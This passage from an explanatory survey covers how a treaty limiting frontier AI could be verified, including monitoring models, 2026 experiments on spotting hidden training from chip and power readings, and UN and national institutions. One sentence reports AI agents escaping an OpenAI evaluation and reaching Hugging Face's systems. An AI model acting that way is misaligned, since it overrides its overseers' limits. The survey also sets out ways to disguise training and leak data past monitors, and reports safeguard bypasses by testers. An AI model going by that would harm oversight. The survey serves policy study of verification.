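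Scher also expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement came into force. People would object less to constant surveillance of software than of scientists. But a small model doing forbidden research on a home computer would be harder to find than a person.

Inspectors would first need to know which research was illegal. Scher left that question open, and the 2025 draft assigns it to a division of the technical body. Where the line is drawn matters because a method that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans might also help a general-purpose model.

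### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even if research stopped completely, more chips would make cheating faster. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* to test plans such as one from the AI Futures Project. Under that forecasting group's plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

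In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower, and both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly starts again on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower at first advances mostly by picking up the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

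Both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that waits a year before cheating has four times as much compute and catches up in 8.6 months. One that waits two years catches up in 5.7 months. By then the time to react has more than halved, even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a cheat. Suppose monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in an open race, worth R to it. If nobody catches it in time, it gets T, the value of a successful breakout. It will comply if cooperation, worth C, is at least as good as that gamble, which requires:

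m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2 and R at 1, so the logarithm is 0.383. With a 12-month window, monitors need about 0.032 findings a month, which gives them only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. In Gan's model, that is enough to deter cheating because cooperation is worth nearly as much as a successful breakout and getting caught is much worse than either. A country that cheats anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of success.

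Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither country will accept a cost greater than its gain from cooperating, C − R = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Together, the two conditions require a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
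|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but the burden on the two countries would outweigh the agreement's value to them.

Gan found two ways to make the agreement last longer. If the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes less dangerous and therefore more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds through month 31.8. That limit means that the model no longer applies, not that cooperation breaks down. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and by then too little of it is left for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts anyway.

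Changes in the other direction do more damage. If the leader needs two months to restart, the date moves to month 10.9, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. They also never agree at the original cost if the follower, still six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research, because it could then catch up in 4.4 months.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that some of the values behind them are not based on evidence. In the model, falling behind for a while also counts as a decisive loss, although in Gan's example a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first. The follower can also run its whole normal research programme in secret, which would be difficult with inspectors in every large data centre.

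The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates, since it requires only a growing stock of chips that a cheat could use. If growth in compute stopped, the window would stop shrinking. The 2025 draft would slow that growth by capping chip production and banning the design of better chips, at great cost to chipmakers. Gan does not model these measures.

### How the agreement would end

Governments will want to know how long a treaty would bind them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover the withdrawal of a single country.

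For AI, Finke imagines raising the compute limit in steps as the risk falls. It is hard to find a condition for doing so that is both accurate and easy to verify. A fixed date is clear, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with its verdict or dislike giving up the decision. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record of several years of solving problems in AI control, but it would be easy to dispute whether these had been met.

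Finke recommends combining the two approaches. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and an organisation founded at the start would use that time to work out the conditions for safe development. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to reach the limit, a member could leave and respond before that country's new data centre was running.

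A four-month notice period would be awkward under Gan's assumptions, because a government could give notice, wait, and then race legally with all the chips it had accumulated during the pause. Caps on chip production would limit that too.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that under their agreement people would give up useful AI, the industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would lose its lead. They reply that people could keep today's models, that research on specific applications could continue, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Their case depends almost entirely on that last figure. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or expects ordinary regulation to deal with it, has little reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

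They also considered a shorter pause, or waiting until the danger is clearer. They object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous one exists, inspectors have to control everything people do with it. More chips and better algorithms will also make verification harder, and Gan's model supports this. These are good reasons to prepare early, but they do not establish that a halt has to last for decades.

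The draft would allow considerable intrusion. Foreign officials would read training code, and governments would track where certain scientists worked. The draft limits this with supervised access, records of who looked at what, and a ban on removing data or storage devices. Inspectors could still remember the most valuable secrets they read, since in AI these are often ideas short enough to write on one page.

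Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that such powers could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement a handful of people at one company might end up in control of a superintelligence. They propose to define the powers narrowly and share them between countries, though mostly between two governments. Other countries would open their data centres to an organisation in which they initially had no vote, and the draft says only that the council may add members.

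Countries outside the agreement could undermine it. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that if both countries paused, the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, which would also give those countries a reason to join. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger measures to disrupt a project. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a special case because many governments do not recognise it as a state. It already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and the drafters suggest a similar one.

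No government appears to have proposed a treaty like this by late 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, even though tens of thousands of people had just signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's AI work more visible, then adding the limits.

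## Experiments of 2026 on telling what a data centre is computing

The draft treaty of 2025 would make owners switch off declared chips whenever inspectors could not rule out forbidden work. The burden of that rule depends on how well inspectors can tell training from the other jobs a chip might do. The layered plans of 2024 and 2025 proposed chip records, network taps and power sensors for this purpose, but there were few measurements of how well any of them worked until researchers began making more in 2026.

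### The 95 per cent figure

Policy papers had relied heavily on one 2022 result by Weiss and colleagues, whose classifier (a program that sorts recordings into categories) had distinguished AI workloads of ten designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) cited it in *Governing Through the Cloud*, where they suggested that cloud companies could recognise their customers' workloads from data they already collected for billing. They warned that the result might not hold for the largest AI systems in commercial operation.

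The number is also easy to misread. It is based on records from a computing cluster at MIT. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released these records as a public contest in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They had run 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 chips and labelled each with the type of neural network it trained. The 26 types were all variants of ten basic designs. Contestants had to name the type from one minute of readings, such as the chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. A random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, got 93 per cent right with a minute from the middle of each job but only 82 per cent with the first minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

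All 3,430 jobs were AI training, so a high score shows only that a program can tell which network someone is training. An inspector needs to know whether the chips are training anything at all. No one on the cluster was trying to hide their work, either.

### Ansari's ratings

In April 2026, Ansari of the University of Chester repeated the 95 per cent figure in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026). Ansari described it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but added that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. The paper reviewed the literature on 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated how close each was to use. The table gives the ratings for five of the monitoring methods.

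| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Cover one company's customers, and no privately owned data centres |
| Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative customers, and after more engineering against evasion | Untested against disguised workloads |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs engineering but no basic research | A customer can divide its work between companies |
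| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection, and after more engineering for recognising AI | Cannot distinguish training from climate simulation without other signals |
| A counter of operations inside the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least developed, including counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Ansari cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari argued that chips do not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal.

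These ratings are Ansari's judgements, based on other people's papers. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari had little evidence on power monitoring, and knew of no published study that measured how often it would mistake other work for training.

### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a large training run, every chip runs its share of the data through the model, then works backwards to calculate how the parameters should change. The chips draw a lot of power while they do this. They then exchange results so that all of them can make the same update, and they draw less power because much of their arithmetic hardware is waiting for data. Since the chips do this in sync, the whole data centre's power draw rises and falls with each step.

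In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a model of this cycle that other researchers had based on published measurements. In that model, a step takes about a second, calculation fills 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

Inference has no such regular beat. Users send requests at irregular times, some short and some long, and the software that serves them adds and removes requests at every step. The chips' power still varies, but the ups and downs are spread over many different rates. (Inference can be regular in some cases, for example when a company runs a model over a large stored collection of documents.)

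To turn this into a test, a verifier calculates a score for each recording, such as how strongly the power repeats at a steady rate. Scores vary among honest recordings too, so the verifier collects many of them and sets a threshold that only a few exceed. If 1 per cent of honest recordings exceed it, the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. The detection rate is the share of training recordings above the same threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more training.

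Even a low false-alarm rate can cause a lot of work. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so at a rate of 1 per cent an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Accuracy, the share of all recordings that a program labels correctly, can hide this because it combines false alarms with missed training and depends on how much of the sample is training.

### Routine readings from the chip

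*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reports the test that Ansari had found missing. Rahman works at MIRI, whose researchers wrote the 2025 draft treaty. He and Tajdari tested whether a verifier could recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected nine kinds of reading, each once a second. This does not measurably slow the chip, and it reveals nothing directly about the owner's code, data or model.

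Researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest included scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then used a random forest to classify each 30-second stretch as training or not.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else. They also left each model of chip out of the training data in turn, and the classifier still identified ordinary jobs on that chip with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so inspectors might not have to rebuild their classifier for every new chip.

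Average accuracy fell to about 92 per cent against disguises that were new to the classifier, and ranged from 43 to 87 per cent in the hardest cases.

A cloud company could use this method fairly soon, because its customers control their own programs but not the system that reports the readings, so they cannot easily forge the readings. When a government inspects another government's data centre, the readings pass through software that the owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply there only if the owner cannot replace the monitoring program or alter the readings, either on the chip or on their way to the verifier. They left the hardware needed to prevent such tampering to others. They also tested no more than eight chips at a time. Training across several chips was, however, easier to recognise than training on one, because the exchange of data leaves additional traces.

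### Recording what enters and leaves

Another design published in June, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), would put a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world, so that nobody could send out the results of undeclared work without leaving a record. Someone who secretly trains a model will usually want to take it out of the data centre, so the design does not need to recognise the workload.

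The owner would store all the data that passed through the device, which would hash the data and send the verifier only the hashes. Later the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data at a secure facility, where a computer could repeat the declared job and compare the results. A modest sample would be enough, as with Shavit's inspections of chips. With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand.

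The device would also overwrite the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, and release messages on a fixed schedule.

The new part of the proposal is a way for the two sides to trust the device. China might worry about an American-made processor inside it, and the United States about a Chinese one, so Cankaya and colleagues would let each side supply its own processors and watch the other's. Optical splitters, simple parts that divide the light in a fibre, would give the owner a copy of everything that went to the verifier, so the owner could confirm that it contained only hashes. When the device needed random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two, so neither could choose the result.

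Some information could still get out. Repeating an AI job does not always give exactly the same answer, because of small differences in rounding, and a verifier who tolerates those differences leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. That sounds negligible, but a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would leak up to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁷ bits per second

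At that rate, a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) would leak out in 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer. Even so, it means the device could not yet provide its intended guarantee at a very large inference site. Cankaya and colleagues hope to solve this by making AI calculations exactly repeatable, which some developers have already done under fixed conditions.

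Nobody had built the device. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They pointed to commercial equipment that works at such speeds, and thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The design assumes that inspectors have closed every other route by which data could leave the building, including radio. Even then, it would do little about secret work whose result fits in a few words.

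### A probe on the power cable

A verifier who distrusts the chip's own readings can instead measure the electricity it draws. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Kulp had helped write the six-layer verification plan, which included sensors of this kind.

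The probe took about ten million readings a second, and each recording lasted five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of undisguised work: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other jobs, such as sorting numbers or copying memory. The AI jobs used 17 published language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. Their program sorted the recordings into the three categories with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

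A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so the program could not rely on the pauses that mark a large training run. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's parameters. The current dips because memory speed limits that operation more than arithmetic does, and inference does not produce the same pattern. Nearly all the useful information was in slow changes, below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95 per cent, which suggests that inspectors could use much cheaper recorders.

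They also tested four ways of disguising training, each with a detector that had learned from the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An additional rule raised the result for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

This was a real measurement that did not depend on the owner's software, but it covered only one chip. Its examples of inference included only the stage in which a model processes a prompt, not the one in which it generates an answer. Using the method under a treaty would mean giving inspectors physical access to the chips, protecting the probes from tampering and probably having someone on site continuously.

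### How much work a power meter can miss

Many treaty proposals limit compute, so a verifier may want to know how much computation a data centre did as well as what kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how far power-meter readings could be used to determine the amount. Baker is Mauricio Baker, who led the six-layer plan.

Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total number of operations. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, where the data are stored and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. A verifier has to accept any reading that the declared job could have produced at its most wasteful, so an owner could run the job efficiently and use the remaining energy for hidden work.

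Leaving aside a smaller allowance for cooling and other overheads, the energy limit on hidden work is:

h × (r₁ − r₀) / r_c

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per operation that the job might need, and r_c is the lowest energy per operation for hidden work. The result is a fraction of the chip's total capacity in the declared number format. Suppose the declared job uses half the chip's capacity and needs between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work needs 0.5. The meter then cannot rule out hidden work equal to half the chip's capacity.

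The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared job leaves free. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, can do 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit one. If the declared job uses the 16-bit format and takes half the time, the chip can do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have done 16-bit operations in the whole time. The final bound is the lower of the two limits.

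With measurements from A100s, the worst-case bound on the work a power meter alone could miss was 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This somewhat overstates the danger, because it assumes the least favourable value of every quantity at once. But a schedule designed to deceive still hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

The bound fell to 0.059 when Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier much more to work with, including the ability to rerun the declared job under the conditions observed. That is a large improvement, and it supports the idea of combining power sensors with a trusted cluster. It may still not be enough for a strict treaty. At their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 30-day month. If the same bound applied to them, the hidden work could reach:

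0.059 × 2.6 × 10²⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2025 draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared job really ran, which someone would have to check separately.

### A meter for the whole site

A probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. The same three researchers therefore studied a single meter on the power supply to a rack or a building, in the paper that describes training's one-second cycle. They had no access to suitable measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated its power draw. The main job was training in half the simulations and inference in the other half, and several small training jobs ran in the background in all of them.

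The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and chips slow down when they overheat or their connections become congested. A program that looks for one fixed rate soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that follows a signal as its rate changes.

The method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power repeats at each of 23 rates, between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then finds the best path from the first piece to the last, adding points for strong repetition and subtracting a point each time the path moves to a neighbouring rate. The final score is the average per piece. Training produces a continuous path of strong repetition, even if the rate shifts over time. In inference, the strong repetition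 is scattered across rates, so a path has to keep changing rate and loses points. One inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, however much the rhythm drifted in the simulations. A simpler test for a fixed rate detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with a moderate amount. The meter can be ordinary, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third, because the ups and downs largely cancelled out.

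Training runs last for weeks, so the researchers also combined the five-minute results. They compared each new recording with 5,000 simulated recordings from honest sites, and calculated p, roughly the share of those that scored at least as high. The verifier keeps a running total, which starts at 1, and multiplies it after each recording by:

1 / (2√p)

An unremarkable recording, with p at 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.7. One that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so two such recordings at the start would trigger it. At an honest site, ordinary recordings soon bring the total back down after an occasional high score. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, there were three false alarms.

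The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but a day of monitoring still caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In a small trial, the disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model equally well.

These numbers are encouraging for such a cheap device, but their accuracy depends on how realistic the simulation is. The training half uses published measurements, although nobody outside the industry could check it against a real site because companies keep those data private. The researchers invented the inference half, based on how serving software works, and did not compare it with real recordings. If inference at a real site were more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would rise.

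The method detects a regular rhythm, which is not proof of training. The power controls of a single A100 produced a cycle within the range that the method searches, and some scientific programs might do the same. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the verifier would also have to decide whether a rhythm came from a permitted run or a forbidden one. Some data centres may smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid, in which case the verifier would need a meter closer to the chips.

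### Checking the declared work instead

All these classifiers look for signs of training. A verifier could instead record what the owner's permitted work looks like and raise an alarm when the chip does anything else. Scher and Thiergart suggested this in 2024. In November 2026, Kimpson published *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which reported what he believed was the first test of the idea with sensors outside the chip.

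Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. The declared work was inference (reading prompts and generating answers) and idle time. He gave a program examples of the declared work but none of training. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds.

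The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That figure makes the method look better than it should, because the chip was idle for almost all of those hours and generated answers for only about half an hour. The method raised no false alarms in that half-hour, but Kimpson acknowledged that such a short test cannot rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

The method depends on the reference recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. He called this a loud failure, since inspectors would notice it at once. He used one set of recordings to train the program on what was normal and another to set its alarm threshold. When only the second set included idle time, the threshold rose so far that the program missed all 188 episodes. This silent failure is worse, because there were no false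 alarms to suggest that anything was wrong. An operator who tampered with the recordings could cause the same kind of failure.

Kimpson therefore recommended that inspectors witness the reference recordings and occasionally test the monitor with training runs they have arranged themselves. Kimpson also recommended recording on several days, because in a rough check, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of honest work from other days.

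An alarm from this method means only that the work was not declared. When the chip ran undeclared jobs unrelated to AI, the program was also in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compared this with an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation. This seems reasonable for a treaty, provided that owners can declare everything they do, which would be hard for a research laboratory that tries new programs every day.

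Kimpson also tested two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged all of his honest prompt-reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of it but missed one of the hidden training runs completely. These results suggest that a classifier may fail when inspectors take it to another site, even if the chips are the same. They do not show that Gargiulo and Kulp's results were wrong, because Kimpson used different recording equipment and a different language model.

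His own test used one language model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. The simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government would.

### From one chip to ten thousand

| Study | Scale | Operator | Evidence | Needed before use under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Jobs on a university cluster | Honest | Real readings | Examples of work other than training |
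| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to eight chips | Honest and dishonest | Real readings | Chips whose readings the owner cannot forge |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Design for a whole site | Dishonest | Estimates | A working device, and repeatable AI calculations |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip | Honest and dishonest | Real measurements | Tests on other chips and on generating answers |
| Kimpson and colleagues, on hidden compute | A100 chips | Dishonest | Real measurements and calculation | A trusted way to rerun declared work |
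| Kimpson and colleagues, on site power | A whole site | Honest and dishonest | Simulation | Measurements from a real data centre |
| Kimpson | One chip | Dishonest, but not adapting | Real measurements | Larger models and a longer list of permitted work |

The measurements come from small systems, and the results for whole sites come from simulations or estimates. Scaling up could help a verifier in one respect, because the rhythm in power draw is much stronger when many chips work together. On a single A100, the rhythm changed power draw by only about 0.4 per cent.

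False alarms, however, increase with the number of chips. If Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06 per cent held at a site with 10,000 chips running only inference, the program would wrongly flag about 300 of them in any half-minute. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, would mean about 1,100 an hour at the same site. No inspectorate could investigate that many. It could respond only when many chips set off alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once. But none of these studies tested such a rule on a large cluster.

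The evidence also comes from a small group. Kimpson worked on three of the seven studies and Baker on two, and Amodo Design hosted the H200s for both experiments that used current probes. Most of the researchers have published their data or code, so others can check the results and try to defeat the detectors. None of the methods would help to find a hidden site.

A company with a large cluster could settle much of the uncertainty about site power by letting researchers attach a meter while it trained a model and then while it served customers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham were planning to use an external meter to study training on many chips, but in October they did not have the equipment.

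## What governments and the UN have set up since 2023

Governments set up new bodies for AI before a working verification method existed, and they mostly chose bodies that did not need one. By December 2026 there were two international scientific panels, a network of national testing institutes, a treaty organisation in Shanghai and plans for an incident line between Washington and Beijing, but no country had the right to inspect another's data centres.

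### Two scientific panels

The IPCC model produced results first. In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version of the report that Rishi Sunak had announced at Bletchley. They published the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Ninety-six experts worked on the full version, with an advisory panel that 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated. A second edition followed in February 2026.

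The International AI Safety Report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well developers can prevent it, and it leaves policy to governments. Its experts decide the final text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line. This allows the report to appear every year, but it also makes the findings easier for a government to ignore. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

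Bengio's group wrote that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt unnecessary rules, and if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. The dilemma is harder to resolve for verification than for most policies, because secure chips and sensors would take years to develop even after governments decided they wanted them.

The summits that followed Bletchley paid less attention to safety, as their names suggest. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 was followed by an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, but China signed it.

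UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. Each year they review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and write a summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

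The panel released its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026, according to Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme. He argued that all the UN's work on AI treats the technology as something countries receive and then have to manage. He wrote that the UN has no meaningful presence where companies build the most advanced models, and no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

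That same month, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. The panel can assess what others publish about such an incident, but its mandate gives it no power to demand a company's records.

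Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. The General Assembly scheduled an informal session for 15 December to build support for the second meeting.

### What Europe calls a CERN for AI

The European Commission has funded projects along the lines of a CERN for AI, but for a different purpose from the one researchers had in mind. At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. She likened the public-private partnership to a CERN for AI. In November 2025 the Commission also launched a €107 million pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a virtual institute that helps scientists get the computing power, data and training they need to use AI in their own fields.

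In 2023, Ho and colleagues described a joint project to work out how to make AI safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a single isolated laboratory with a ban on advanced training everywhere else. The European schemes follow neither proposal and aim mainly to help Europe catch up with American and Chinese companies. Rivals outside Europe therefore have no part in them, and companies that train models in a gigafactory would not have to share what they learn about safety.

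Under a treaty, the gigafactories would be among the sites to inspect. If its chips were H100s, one gigafactory could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. The gigafactories could also be useful to a verifier, because governments that help pay for a data centre could ask its operator to let researchers install meters there.

### The agency that the UN put off

António Guterres's AI advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body's members considered an international agency for AI but decided not to recommend one yet. They wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement powers. They left governments to judge when the risks had reached that point.

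For the time being they recommended the scientific panel, the regular dialogue, a fund and training for poorer countries, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did so in large part because many countries had been left out of earlier efforts. Of seven recent international AI initiatives they examined, seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed the same divide with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Governments may agree that AI is risky, but those in developing countries often have different risks in mind from those in the few countries that lead the technology.

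The UN has 193 members, so starting with the poorest countries' needs was sensible. But research on verification did not have to wait for an agency, and none of the advisory body's main recommendations was a programme to develop verification methods. If the risks become acute, an agency founded in response will need those methods immediately.

China has helped to create an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty in July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), and 38 had signed by late November, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, 2026). The site lists the organisation's tasks as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies,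 running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into fields such as industry and medicine.

These tasks resemble the IAEA's work of spreading nuclear technology, and include nothing like its safeguards.

### What the safety institutes test

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. A year later ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, formed an international network of such institutes. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

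Their staff test what a new model could help someone do. They ask it for help with biological or chemical weapons, give it hacking tasks in simulated networks, and try to get around its refusals. In November 2024, the two institutes published the results of one of their first joint tests, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and the American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. These tests are useful because a company can still fix weaknesses it learns about before release.

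The institutes depend on voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina points out that companies benefit from taking part because an outside test gives them a credential and a defence against the charge that nobody is watching them.

The institutes could not reliably detect a country cheating on a treaty. Suppose the United States and China had agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An institute would examine the models that companies gave it, but would learn nothing about one that a company or defence ministry had kept back. For the models it did receive, it would see how they answered questions, which is poor evidence of how much compute was used to train them. China would also have to take an American or British institute's results on trust.

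Testing could still be part of an agreement. If two governments ever limited what models may do, rather than how much compute goes into them, they would need a shared set of tests, and the institutes have more practice at testing models than anyone else in government. The governments would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use.

Countries other than the US have reason to want more than the current arrangement gives them. In June 2026, after reports that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Accascina writes that the government then allowed the company to release its most capable model to about a hundred American institutions.

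He proposes a small UN unit to evaluate models, to which the companies would extend the agreements they already have with the British and American governments. He expects the objection that neither the United States nor China wants outsiders in its laboratories. He answers that two rivals also dominated nuclear technology in 1953, yet the IAEA was operating four years later. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the early IAEA had few safeguards to apply and inspected hardly anything in either country. His unit might give smaller countries independent information about products they rely on, but it would not help the United States and China check each other.

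### The calls of September 2026

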